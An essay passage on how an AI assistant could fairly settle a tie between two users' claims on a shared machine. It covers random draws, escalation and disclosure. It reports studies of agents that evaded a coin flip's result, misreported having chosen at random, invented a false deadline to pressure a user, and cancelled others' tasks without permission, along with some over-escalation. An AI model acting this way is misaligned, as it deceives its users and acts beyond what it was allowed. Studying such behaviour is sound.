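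In a simulated company, four employees leave their personal agents to divide two tasks. Each task needs one data scientist, and the team has two, Alice and Carol. The first task also involves working with an engineer who has repeatedly harassed both women. Each has told friends in private messages that she wants to avoid him, and neither knows the other's situation. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal them, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for concrete reasons. An agent that wants the second task can therefore give a false reason, reveal the true one, refuse to explain or give in. The task board locks after half an hour, and in the main experiment only 16 of 70 runs with open models ended with both tasks staffed.

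An agent mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots in 11 of 80 runs of a version with stricter confidentiality instructions, and a coin was flipped in only two. In one of those, Carol lost, but her agent kept its claim on the second task, so the first had no data scientist. In the other, Carol's agent had publicly promised to abide by the result, and it moved to the first task when it lost. Elsewhere, agents mostly refused. One objected in the company's chat that a toss would reopen a closed decision, but in its private reasoning, the real problem was a 50% chance that Carol would end up with the engineer. Taraz and colleagues offer these runs as individual examples, and two completed flips are too few to show that a prior promise makes agents keep to the result.

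I find it hard to blame the agents that refused. A coin toss can settle which of two people bears an unavoidable loss, but nobody should have to accept an even chance of working with someone who has harassed her. The company's manager should have dealt with the engineer instead. Before drawing lots, an agent should check that either person could fairly be asked to accept the losing result, as Ana or Ben could be asked to give up the machine for an afternoon. If Ana and Ben each had their own agent, those agents might still resist a toss whenever they expected to do better by holding out, which is a reason for both sides to agree to the draw beforehand and let something neutral carry it out.

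### A sound procedure for the draw

These failures suggest five steps, which the assistant could finish in about a minute:

1. *List the eligible claims.* At 13:31, the assistant writes down Ana and Ben and closes the list. The researcher who was only hoping for spare time isn't on it.
2. *Fix the rule.* It writes "heads means Ana, tails means Ben" before any random result exists. It also settles what happens if the tool fails: an error message with no result allows a second attempt, and anything else counts as the result.
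3. *Use an outside random source.* The result comes from a coin-flip function, never from the model's own idea of a random choice.
4. *Record the result.* The list, the rule, the time and the outcome go into a log that the model can't edit.
5. *Do not redraw.* The assistant starts the winner's run.

Ideally the model would handle only the first step. It could pass the two names to a small program that applies a standing rule, makes the draw, writes the log and returns one name. The model would then have nothing to decide after the draw, which is the point where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong when they used the clock. It could still bias the result by leaving a name out or running the program twice, but anyone who read the log would see that.

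The order of the steps also prevents honest mistakes. If Chloe needs the same analysis as Ben, the assistant should discover this while listing the claims, because after the draw it would be hard to tell a correction from an excuse to draw again.

### A draw that both people can check

A log satisfies Ana and Ben only if they trust whoever keeps it. If they don't, they can generate the random result themselves with a method called *commit and reveal*. Each of them secretly writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. They open the envelopes only after both are on the table. If the numbers match, Ana gets the machine, and if they differ, Ben gets it.

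Neither can change a number after seeing the other's, since the envelopes are sealed. The draw is fair as long as one of them picks at random. If Ana picks her number by tossing a coin, it will match Ben's half the time, whatever he wrote. Ben can protect himself in the same way, so neither has to trust the other or the assistant.

Over a network, a digital fingerprint replaces the envelope. This is a short code that anyone can compute from a message but nobody can feasibly turn back into the message. Ana sends Ben the fingerprint of her number, Ben sends Ana the fingerprint of his, and then they reveal the numbers. Each checks that the other's number produces the fingerprint sent earlier. Because there are only two possible numbers, Ben could compute both fingerprints and see which one Ana had sent. To prevent this, she adds a long string of random characters to her number before computing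 the fingerprint, and reveals the string along with the number.

The method has one gap. If Ben reveals his number first, Ana knows at once who has won and can refuse to reveal hers if she has lost. Under the rules, anyone who doesn't reveal by a set time should forfeit.

This draw is a game of matching pennies, so Foster's findings about that game apply to agents that play for their users. If Ana leaves her choice to an agent that always answers "heads", as half the models in *Bongard* did, Ben can beat her every time by writing the opposite. Even when offered random numbers, four of Foster's six models were predictable enough for a well-informed opponent to win about 4% to 14% more than it should have. Ana's agent should get her number from a random source, just as the assistant should get its coin flip from one.

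All this is probably too much trouble for one afternoon on a shared machine, and it works only if both researchers respond before 14:00. It makes more sense when the agents belong to different organisations and nobody keeps a log they all trust.

### Ten ties between the same two people

Recall that if fair coin tosses settle ten ties a year between Ana and Ben, one of them wins at least eight in about one year in nine. That figure comes from a short count. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of winners. Ana wins exactly eight times in 45 of them, nine times in 10 and ten times in 1, which makes 56. The same number favour Ben, so the chance is:

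(56 + 56) / 1,024 ≈ 11%

Among a thousand laboratories with a pair like this, about 109 would have such a lopsided year even with a fair coin. The losers might understandably suspect a fix. An assistant that favoured Ana three times out of four would give her eight or more wins in about 53% of years, while a fair one would do so in about 5%. Eight wins are therefore a reason for suspicion, but the laboratory's own records can't settle the question.

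The developer can find out much more easily, because it can pool the records. A thousand laboratories produce 10,000 such ties a year. If the draws are fair, the person named first in the input should win between about 4,900 and 5,100 of them in 95% of years. If the assistant picks the person named first three times out of four, the total will be near 7,500.

Luck evens out only slowly. The average gap between Ana's wins and Ben's is about 2.5 after ten fair draws and about 8 after a hundred, which is a much smaller share of the draws. Two colleagues who tie a few times a year may never reach the point where the draws feel even, so taking turns has an obvious appeal for them. A compromise is to treat the ties in pairs, tossing a coin for the first and giving the second to whoever lost.

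| Over ten ties | Fresh toss each time | Strict turns | Toss for the first of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of five wins each | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that one person wins eight or more | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Most losses in a row | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Ties whose winner is known in advance | 0 | 9 | 5 |

When people take turns, they can plan around a tie they are sure to win. The last row measures this known drawback. The paired toss removes about half of the advantage this gives them and still guarantees equal totals, so it seems a better choice than strict turns for Ana and Ben.

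With more than two people, it isn't obvious whose turn it is, because Ana may tie with Ben one week and with Chloe the next. The laboratory could keep everyone on a single ordered list, give each tie to whoever is higher on it, and move the winner to the bottom. If the list is Ana, Ben, Chloe and the first tie is between Ana and Ben, Ana wins and the list becomes Ben, Chloe, Ana. Chloe would then win a tie with Ana. The starting order could be drawn at random.

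Whichever method the laboratory prefers, the model shouldn't have to apply it from memory. Foster had each model choose between two letters ten times in a row, with equal probability, while showing it its earlier choices. Five of the six models switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, whereas a coin would switch about half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, a split that independent tosses would have produced in only about 12. A model that can see who won last time may therefore take turns even when asked to run a lottery. After watching Ana win, Ben could then guess that he would win the next tie.

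## Deferral and escalation

A draw takes about a minute, so the assistant can spend most of the half-hour before 14:00 finding out whether it needs one. It could wait in case something changes, ask Ana and Ben to settle the matter themselves, or refer the choice to the head of the laboratory, who has authority over both claims. All three options postpone the decision, but they require different messages to different people.

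| | What the assistant sends | To whom | Time limit | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Nothing | Nobody | 13:55 | Draw lots and start the winner's run |
| Asking the principals | The conflict, the deadline, and a question about whether either will give way | Ana and Ben, at the same moment | 13:50 | Draw lots and start the winner's run |
| Referring the choice | Both claims, what each choice would leave undone, and the default | The head of the laboratory | 13:50 | Draw lots and start the winner's run |

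Every row ends the same way because an agent that hands a choice to somebody else needs a plan for silence.

### Waiting and its deadline

If the assistant waits until 14:00 to decide, it can still run either Ana's or Ben's analysis. Waiting might help if a meeting is cancelled and one of them no longer needs the results. But it also uses up the spare time needed to recover from another fault, and leaves whoever isn't chosen less time to find another machine, so the assistant should wait only if it has something specific to wait for.

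After 14:00, waiting breaks both promises. The assistant can foresee this and could keep one promise by starting either run. If it waits anyway, it can't claim that it stayed neutral or left the question open, because it chose the only one of its three options that helps no one.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the Electric Elves, an early team of software assistants. Each member of a research group at the University of Southern California had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings and order lunch. An early version learned which decisions to leave to its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while a Friday waited to hear whether its user was coming. The researchers then made Friday act on its own after five minutes of silence. This worked better, but one Friday timed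 out and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting, and another postponed a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of handovers in advance. They write H(5)A for a plan that gives the human five minutes to decide and then returns the decision to the agent. A plan can also include a step that allows more time, such as one long postponement instead of fifty short ones. The agent compares plans by how well each party would decide, how likely a reply is by a given time, and how much would be lost by waiting. In the laboratory, waiting loses nothing until 14:00, when the loss jumps to the value of a whole analysis. A sensible plan is H(20)A, in which the assistant asks at 13:35 and takes the decision back at 13:55.

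Letting the assistant choose after a time-out is much safer in an exact tie than it was for Friday. The assistant's pick is as good as anyone else's, whereas Friday, when it acted alone, was guessing at something only its user knew.

An agent can sometimes delay the choice by doing work that both tasks need while it waits for an answer. Suppose both analyses begin with the same hour of data cleaning and then need two hours each. The five hours of work still won't fit into three and a half, but the assistant can start cleaning at 13:30 and need not choose between Ana and Ben until 15:00. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical model of several agents that share one person and can work while they wait. It shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent works.

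### What an answer is worth

Whether to ask depends partly on how much an answer could improve the choice. Let *x* be the value of running Ana's analysis and *y* the value of running Ben's. The better of the two is worth their average plus half the difference between them:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

Suppose one run is worth £800 and the other £500. A fair coin picks each run half the time, so tossing one earns £650 on average. Someone who knows which run is better can therefore beat the coin by at most £150, which is half the difference between the two values.

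The assistant doesn't know the difference when it decides whether to ask, so it has to use the difference it expects. The answer may also come too late, and asking takes up somebody's time. Write *r* for the chance of a timely answer, *c* for the cost of asking and E for an expected value. If a timely answer is equally likely whatever the difference turns out to be, then:

gain from asking ≤ r × E|x − y|/2 − c

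The formula gives an upper limit on the gain from asking, because the person who answers may be mistaken and the assistant's own guess may already be better than a coin flip.

For example, suppose Ben would lose £500 without his results. Ana would lose £800 if her funder's deadline still stands and £200 if the funder has extended it, and the assistant thinks these equally likely. Her expected loss is also £500, so the assistant has no reason to favour either researcher, though their actual losses would differ by £300 whether or not the deadline has been extended. The head of the laboratory knows about the deadline and has a 60% chance of replying in time. Asking would cost about £20 in the head's working time.

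| What the assistant knows | Expected difference | Half of it | Times 60% | Minus £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's loss is £200 or £800, Ben's is £500 | £300 | £150 | £90 | +£70 |
| One loss is £5 larger, but not whose | £5 | £2.50 | £1.50 | −£18.50 |
| Both losses are exactly £500 | £0 | £0 | £0 | −£20 |

In the first row, asking would be worthwhile even if the head replied only one time in seven. In the second, the harm from asking would outweigh any possible benefit, even if the head were certain to reply.

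DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, reach the same threshold from another direction. They compare the cost of asking a person with the cost of acting wrongly, and show that an agent should hand a decision over when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

An agent that can only guess between two options is wrong half the time, so it should ask if asking costs less than half of what an error costs. In the first row of the table, an error costs £300, so an answer that is sure to be correct is worth at most £150.

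The assistant might also find the answer itself. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the chance that another search succeeds after earlier ones have failed. If there is a 50% chance that the funder's email is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to about 17% after one failure and 10% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the email isn't there. The assistant can keep searching after it has asked. In their model, an agent can do this and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

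None of this helps with the original case. If the assistant knows that the claims are exactly equal, a better-informed person can't improve the choice between the two runs, and asking one costs twenty pounds. Asking could still produce a new option, such as a spare machine or an offer from Ben to give way.

### Authority, accountability and consent

An assistant that refers a known tie to the head of the laboratory must therefore have a reason other than getting a better choice. Varshney (2026) suggests one in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*. When an AI system's obligations conflict, he would first rank them by how wrong people would judge each failure to be, and have the system deal with them in that order if time allows. If the obligations conflict structurally, he would add an "intermediary decision node", such as human review, an external audit or an escalation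 protocol, which takes over the conflict from the agent. In the laboratory, both claims would go to the head, and the assistant would carry out her decision. Varshney does not test the proposal. Ana's and Ben's claims would rank equally, so the decision would depend entirely on the added node, and an audit could not settle it by 14:00.

One reason to involve the head is authority. A laboratory that lets an assistant schedule jobs has not necessarily let it choose which of the laboratory's promises to break. If it hasn't, the assistant should refer the choice to the head, even if she then chooses at random. She may also have options the assistant lacks, such as renting another machine or telephoning Ana's funder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a product from Amazon Web Services that separates simple confirmation of an action from "return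 of control", which lets a person change the action or add information before it goes ahead. Return of control is more useful in a tie, because a head who can only approve Ana's run or Ben's has no better options than the assistant.

Authority matters more when the claims differ in kind. The head of a laboratory can decide whether a grant application or results for forty volunteers should come first, but an AI assistant has no standing to make that decision for the laboratory. When the claims are identical, there is no such priority to set, so an assistant already authorised to break ties has no need to refer the choice on grounds of authority.

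Reviewing a series of ties may be a better use of the laboratory head's time than settling any single one. The Electric Elves agents held auctions to decide who would present at the research meeting. Scerri and colleagues noticed that the team could pick the same person week after week even if every agent acted responsibly, so they saw an advantage in giving the human team leader a say. The laboratory head could likewise notice that Ben has lost four ties in a row and change the rule.

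Accountability is a weaker reason to escalate than it looks. Varshney wants a single identifiable human to answer for what an AI system does. He draws on a psychological theory that people can't satisfactorily blame a machine and so look for a person to blame, and that each member of a large group seems less responsible than one person acting alone. A named head gives Ben somebody to complain to. But *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if a person's approvals are only a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than its official settings suggest. The head can also be accountable for a rule she approved in January. She could explain to Ben why the laboratory draws lots, but not why she picked Ana this afternoon, since in a true tie there is no reason to give.

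The assistant should seek *consent* from Ana and Ben, not the head, because only they can give up their own claims or accept a draw. The head can set rules for the machine, but she can't give up Ben's claim for him.

The head can help most with an exact tie by deciding before the outage who may break ties and how. A referral at 13:30 makes sense if she hasn't done that, or if she might have a way to avoid the choice.

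### Letting Ana and Ben settle it

The assistant should send both researchers the same message at the same time. It should say that only one analysis can finish by 17:00, ask whether each is willing to give way, and explain that it will draw lots at 13:50 unless someone does. Either researcher can end the conflict by giving way, or they can agree on another arrangement. A reply that only repeats "I need it" changes nothing, because the assistant already knows that.

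If the assistant treated such a reply as a vote, it would favour whoever was more often able to reply in time. Suppose Ana replies within the time limit on 90% of days and Ben, who teaches in the afternoons, on 50%. If only one of them replies, the assistant serves that person; otherwise, it draws lots. Ana is the only one to reply on 45% of days. Both or neither reply on another 50%, and she wins half of those draws, which adds 25%. Her chance is therefore 70% and Ben's is 30%, although their claims are equal. Counting only offers to give way removes this advantage and prevents the assistant from treating Ben's silence as an offer.

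Both people may give way, each assuming that the other needs the machine more. The assistant shouldn't then leave the machine idle. It can treat each offer as applying only if the other person still wants the run, and return to the draw. Over many ties, the more accommodating person will lose more often, so the assistant could reasonably let someone who gives way today go first next time.

The message has to give the real deadline. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes a simulated negotiation over firewood, food and water in which an agent consulted its user about a proposed deal, invented a two-minute limit, and threatened to finalise the deal unless the user objected in time. An assistant could put similar pressure on Ben by telling him to answer "immediately" when it has twenty minutes. It should tell him the time of the draw and the latest time a run can start,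 so that he knows how long he has to answer.

Some people will argue their case anyway, and language models are poor at resisting. Yang and colleagues' warning that a model without an arbitration rule may favour assertive writing applies to replies as much as to requests. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with more than one person, found that these assistants could settle conflicting requests inconsistently. An assistant negotiating for one person could also give in to pressure from another by making concessions or revealing how far its own user would go. The laboratory's assistant can limit this by reconsidering only when it receives new facts, such as a changed deadline, checking them in the records where possible, and disregarding repeated messages about how important the work is.

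Asking for reasons can also expose information that people may have good reason to keep private. In the simulated company that Taraz and colleagues studied, 135 agents tried to get the task that would keep their employee away from the engineer who had harassed her. They had been told to keep personal information confidential, but 41 of them revealed that she wanted to avoid him, mostly in a channel he could read. In all 38 cases where Taraz and colleagues read the agent's reasoning, a procedural event had prompted the disclosure, such as a coin flip, a ruling, an approaching deadline or a direct yes-or-no question. The assistant should therefore collect replies privately and ask only whether someone will give way. Ben may need his results today because of a medical appointment, but Ana doesn't have to know that.

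### Principals with no common superior

If Ana and Ben worked for different organisations, no laboratory head would have authority over both. *MPAC*, the protocol for agents that work for different people, would then determine whose decision counts. Before a conflict escalates, only the people whose plans are at stake or an arbiter they have appointed can settle it. Once it escalates, only the arbiter or the person it was escalated to can do so. The software rejects decisions from anyone else, and an agent can't become the arbiter by declaring itself one.

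Agents can also record a position on a conflict, marking it as seen, accepted or disputed. In one demonstration, two separate instances of Claude planned to change the same files, one to fix a security fault and the other to tidy up duplicated code. Both concluded that the security fix should go first. In another, agents for a family planning a trip scheduled a comfortable guesthouse for the second day and camping for the third. Neither demonstration involved a tie, because the security fix was more urgent and the family could divide the days, but they show that agents can settle some disputes without involving the people they represent. In a real tie, Ana's agent would need her permission before giving up her claim, because she would bear the loss.

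*MPAC* is less suitable when nobody settles the conflict. After a set time, it freezes whatever the agents are competing for and rejects new changes to it. With shared files, a freeze protects everyone's existing work, and the parties can resume later. On the shared machine, Ana and Ben would both lose their results if a freeze lasted past 14:00. Agents that compete for something available only for a limited time need an earlier time limit and a different default, such as a random draw that their principals accepted when they joined.

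### When language models ask, and whether they wait

Most recent experiments test whether models ask for information that somebody has. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026), human experts removed essential details from 300 programming and database tasks or made them unclear. Each task had three to five of these gaps, which an agent usually discovered only after starting work. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered questions that targeted a real gap. A model passed a task if it solved it at least once in three attempts. On the database tasks, the four models tested did far worse when they had to decide what to ask.

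| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for good questions, and both its questions and its results improved. About a fifth of the gaps were contradictory requirements, which resemble the assistant's conflict. But each contradiction had one correct resolution that the simulated colleague knew, so a model could score perfectly by asking about every conflict, including ones where a real colleague would have nothing to add.

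When an agent asks for information also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in over 6,000 runs. In one set of tasks, agents that didn't know the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. Late answers could even do harm. Agents that learned which data to use only when they were 90% finished succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never learned it. In software repair, though, a late answer about the rules still helped.

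In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assistant with the same habits might start Ana's run and only then ask whether she could wait.

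An agent that asks must also wait for the answer before acting. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 conflicts in which a new task needs something that an existing task is already using, such as memory, a file or a meeting room. The agents could stop the existing task but didn't know who owned it or whether they were allowed to stop it. Across 17 models and three software set-ups, agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 57.1% of runs. For example, Qwen3.8-Max was asked to book a room for a client meeting and cancelled another team's regular meeting to free one.

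When agents reported the conflict, they interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs and stopped to let the user decide in only 19.4%. Adding a sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting existing work cut interference by about seven percentage points, to roughly half of all runs. The existing tasks already held their positions, so these conflicts weren't ties, and Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. It is still the closest evidence on an assistant that might message Ben at 13:35 and take the machine from him at 13:36. The laboratory would be safer if the scheduling software refused to start a contested run before the announced time.

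DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the threshold at which models hand a decision to a person. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Before each prediction, a model received the accuracy of a simple rule on cases of that kind. It then either acted on its prediction or passed the case to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano handed over half at about 91%. Two models from the same company might therefore treat the same close call very differently, and bigger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

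Explaining the penalties for errors and for asking helped models that could reason about them. When an error carried four times the penalty of asking, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty 64.7% of the time by default, and 87.1% when it was told the penalties and reasoned for longer. Training on worked calculations helped even more. A small Qwen model trained this way made only one error, in a case where acting and asking had the same expected penalty, so either choice was acceptable.

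Agents can also escalate too often. In one case from *DiscernBench* (2026), three AI specialists advised a system on a routine request to a librarian. Two recommended helping in both rounds of discussion, but the system followed the third and escalated the request because its subject was related to security. In other cases, the system escalated requests that it had enough evidence and authority to refuse. By contrast, models lean towards deciding for themselves when instructions of equal authority conflict. *Silent Arbitration* found that they took one side in 45% of responses and refused in only 2%.

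How often a model asks questions in everyday use doesn't show whether it asks about the right things. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that Claude pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and asks roughly twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones. That pattern is sensible when information is missing, but a tie between obligations can leave the agent without an answer even when the task is simple and fully specified.

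### Reviewers with too many requests

Each referral also takes some of the head's attention. In the earlier example, an outage of this length made a promise impossible to keep about five times a year in a single laboratory, few enough for one person to handle easily. If the assistant also asks the head to approve forty routine actions a day, those five conflicts are among ten thousand requests a year.

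People stop reading requests that come this often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who receive repeated approval requests scrutinize them less, until they review them by reflex. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. Some users had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. Others saw a technical command with no indication of what it would do to their files. An agent referring the conflict over the shared machine to the head should therefore explain that Ben will have no results at 17:00 if Ana's run goes ahead, instead of asking the head to approve job 4417.

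The Singapore Consensus reports that, in responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a serious weakness. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions. By that standard, an ordinary exact tie doesn't merit a referral, because the assistant has no uncertainty that the head could resolve, but an unresolved choice between a grant and forty volunteers might merit one.

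When several agents need the same person, somebody has to decide whose question comes first. Wang and colleagues prove that ranking each question by its own agent's situation can't always give the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. Their alternative method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its total penalty was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules for deciding when to ask. Their model adds the same penalty for each period of delay, but a question about Ana and Ben loses all its value at 14:00, so the laboratory's queue would also need to remove expired questions.

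The person who answers should have nothing to gain from the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the reviewer's role from that of anyone who benefits from the agent's proposal. If the head is a co-author on Ana's paper, the assistant should send the referral to someone else. The same work suggests monitoring whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who stop asking questions are probably no longer examining the proposals.

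Careless review is especially hard to detect when the options are tied. If the head approves whichever name the assistant lists first, her record will show no errors, because neither choice between equal claims is demonstrably wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing reviewers with harmless but clearly mistaken proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. The laboratory could occasionally send the head a patient's dose and a colleague's slide presented as a tie, and see whether she notices that they are not equally important.

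## Disclosure to those affected

The assistant keeps only one of its two promises, whether a coin, the head of the laboratory or the researchers themselves settle the tie. If the coin favours Ana, Ben's remaining options depend on how early the assistant tells him.

| When the assistant tells Ben | What it tells him | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the morning, before accepting his job | Another job already needs three hours, and a long outage would leave time for only one | Refuse, pick another day or agree to a rule for ties |
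| At 13:31, when the conflict appears | Only one analysis can finish by 17:00, and a draw will decide at 13:50 | Give way, correct a mistake or look for another machine |
| At 13:51, after the draw | The other job won, and how | Contest the draw, ask for an extension or seek repair |

Only the morning warning lets Ben avoid the conflict altogether. Ana also has reason to want a warning, because a promise to Ben makes the promise to her less secure. If the machine is free from 09:00, her three-hour job can still be finished after an outage of up to five hours. Once the assistant promises Ben another three hours, it cannot keep both promises if the outage lasts longer than two hours. Ana should therefore know when she books that the assistant may accept other work for the same afternoon.

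These warnings depend on the accuracy of the assistant's estimates. Cheong, Hua and colleagues report in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent can process thirty times as much text in one run of a coding task as in another, and that leading models underestimate how much they use. An assistant that did the analyses itself, instead of launching a program with a known running time, could easily promise too much.

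By 13:30 it is too late to refuse, but Ben may still find another machine. If it is equally fast, it must also start by 14:00. Telling him at 13:31 instead of 13:51 gives him 29 minutes to find one rather than nine. The assistant should suggest at 13:31 that both researchers start looking, even though one of them will not need another machine.

After the draw, Ben can check whether the assistant made a mistake, such as overlooking an email in which Ana gave up the machine or running the draw twice. If he finds a mistake before 14:00, the assistant can still start his analysis in time. After that, a successful complaint can only get him amends and a better procedure next time.

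### A message for Ben

At 13:51 the assistant could send Ben this:

> Your analysis won't be ready by 17:00. The outage left time for only one of the two jobs I had promised for then. They had equal priority, so the laboratory's coin-flip tool picked the other one at 13:50, and it is now running. If you have found another machine that can start by 14:00, I can send your files there now. Otherwise I can start your job here at 16:50 and finish by 19:50. Would you like that slot, or a draft email asking for an extension? The record of the draw is attached. If you see a mistake, it would help to hear from you before 14:00, but you can also write to the head of the laboratory at any time.

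The first sentence gives the fact Ben most needs. The message then mentions both the outage and the draw, because the outage explains why somebody had to lose but not why it was Ben. A notice that blamed only "technical problems" would be true but would hide the choice from him. The message also acknowledges the promise, which matters to Ben whether or not philosophers are right that an unmet obligation leaves a moral residue.

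The assistant should take every fact in the message from the laboratory's records, not from its own recollection. When researchers asked models to choose at random, the models mostly reported that they had done so, even when the choice was deliberate. Cheong and colleagues describe another agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its permanent memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. The scheduling software can fill in the time and result of the draw, so the model only has to supply the wording.

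### Conflicts that models leave unmentioned

Language models often fail to mention conflicts, even ones they can describe when somebody asks. *Silent Arbitration*, published in November 2026, tested this with personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Each prompt gave a model two opposing personas with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. There were eight pairs:

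- a maximally helpful assistant and a cautious one
- an exacting quantitative analyst and a plain-speaking explainer
- a buyer and a seller
- a supportive listener and a critical one
- a risk-taker and a risk-avoider
- a conservative and a progressive
- a moralist who puts duty first and one who counts only total well-being
- an introvert and an extravert

For each pair, the researchers drew twenty ordinary tasks from a published dataset or questionnaire, ten expected to pull towards each persona. One task was to decide whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. The researchers also asked directly whether the two personas were compatible. Five models answered each prompt three times: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A sixth model, DeepSeek-v3.2, classified the answers.

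| What the answer contained | Direct question about compatibility | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that both personas could not be fully satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| Some mention of a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| No mention of a conflict | 4% | 50% |

The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of direct checks but in only half of their task answers. Llama had the largest gap between the two rates, and Gemini was the most likely to mention the conflict unprompted.

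In 45% of the task answers, one persona dominated. Another 30% were compromises, 23% answered from each side separately, and 2% were refusals. On a scale from one persona to the other, 35% of the compromises fell off the midpoint. In the buyer and seller pair, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer and 7% towards the seller. Across all eight pairs, the answers that took a side split almost evenly, 52% to 48%, but there were strong preferences within pairs. The buyer, for instance, dominated more often than the seller by 34 percentage points. An audit of the assistant that pooled results from many laboratories could likewise fail to show that Ben always lost in his.

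The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the order of the personas. Models answered from each side separately more often when the prompt described two personas one after the other, and took a side more often when it merged their traits into one description. So a laboratory might do better to present Ana's and Ben's requests as claims from two people than to summarise them together, though nobody in this study tested that.

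The size of the hidden lean is uncertain. When a second model, GLM-5.2, classified the same answers, it found one-sided answers about as often (47%), but it placed 54% of the compromises off the midpoint instead of 35%. The direct question is also rather leading. Since all eight pairs did conflict, we can't tell from the 96% whether the models would also have reported a conflict between compatible personas.

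The results apply only loosely to Ana and Ben. The five models are small or mid-sized, and each answered single questions in English. A persona also has no claim to anything, so nobody loses an afternoon's work when a model ignores the seller. And a model can blend two personas in one answer, but half an analysis is useless to both researchers.

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for false alarms when testing whether models detect conflicting instructions. They wrote 100 detailed instructions without conflicts, then added contradictions, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Guessing would have scored about 49%. But when given the instructions to carry out, Claude 4.5 Sonnet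 alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict openly in 9%. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5% of the time.

When told to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of instructions with one conflict, but also on 40% of those with none. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a lower false alarm rate, at 22%. An assistant that behaved like this would warn Ana and Ben of conflicts on some afternoons when the machine had time for both.

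Two newer tests found even less disclosure when models act instead of writing. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open models a note about a user's preferences and a developer's written procedure that contradicted it. The note might name one server for a piece of software and the procedure another, and nothing indicated which should take priority. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the model gave no sign of the contradiction. When it called a tool, it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. This probably overstates how silent a working agent would be, because an agent can usually write to its user after the tool has finished.

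Pandey also found that a fixed rule made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to stop and ask the user. Without a rule, it did so in 31 of the 79 runs where it wrote anything. After he added an instruction that the developer's procedure always took precedence, it did so in 11 of 53 such runs. Similarly, an assistant that a laboratory gives a rule for ties could apply the rule and no longer mention the conflict.

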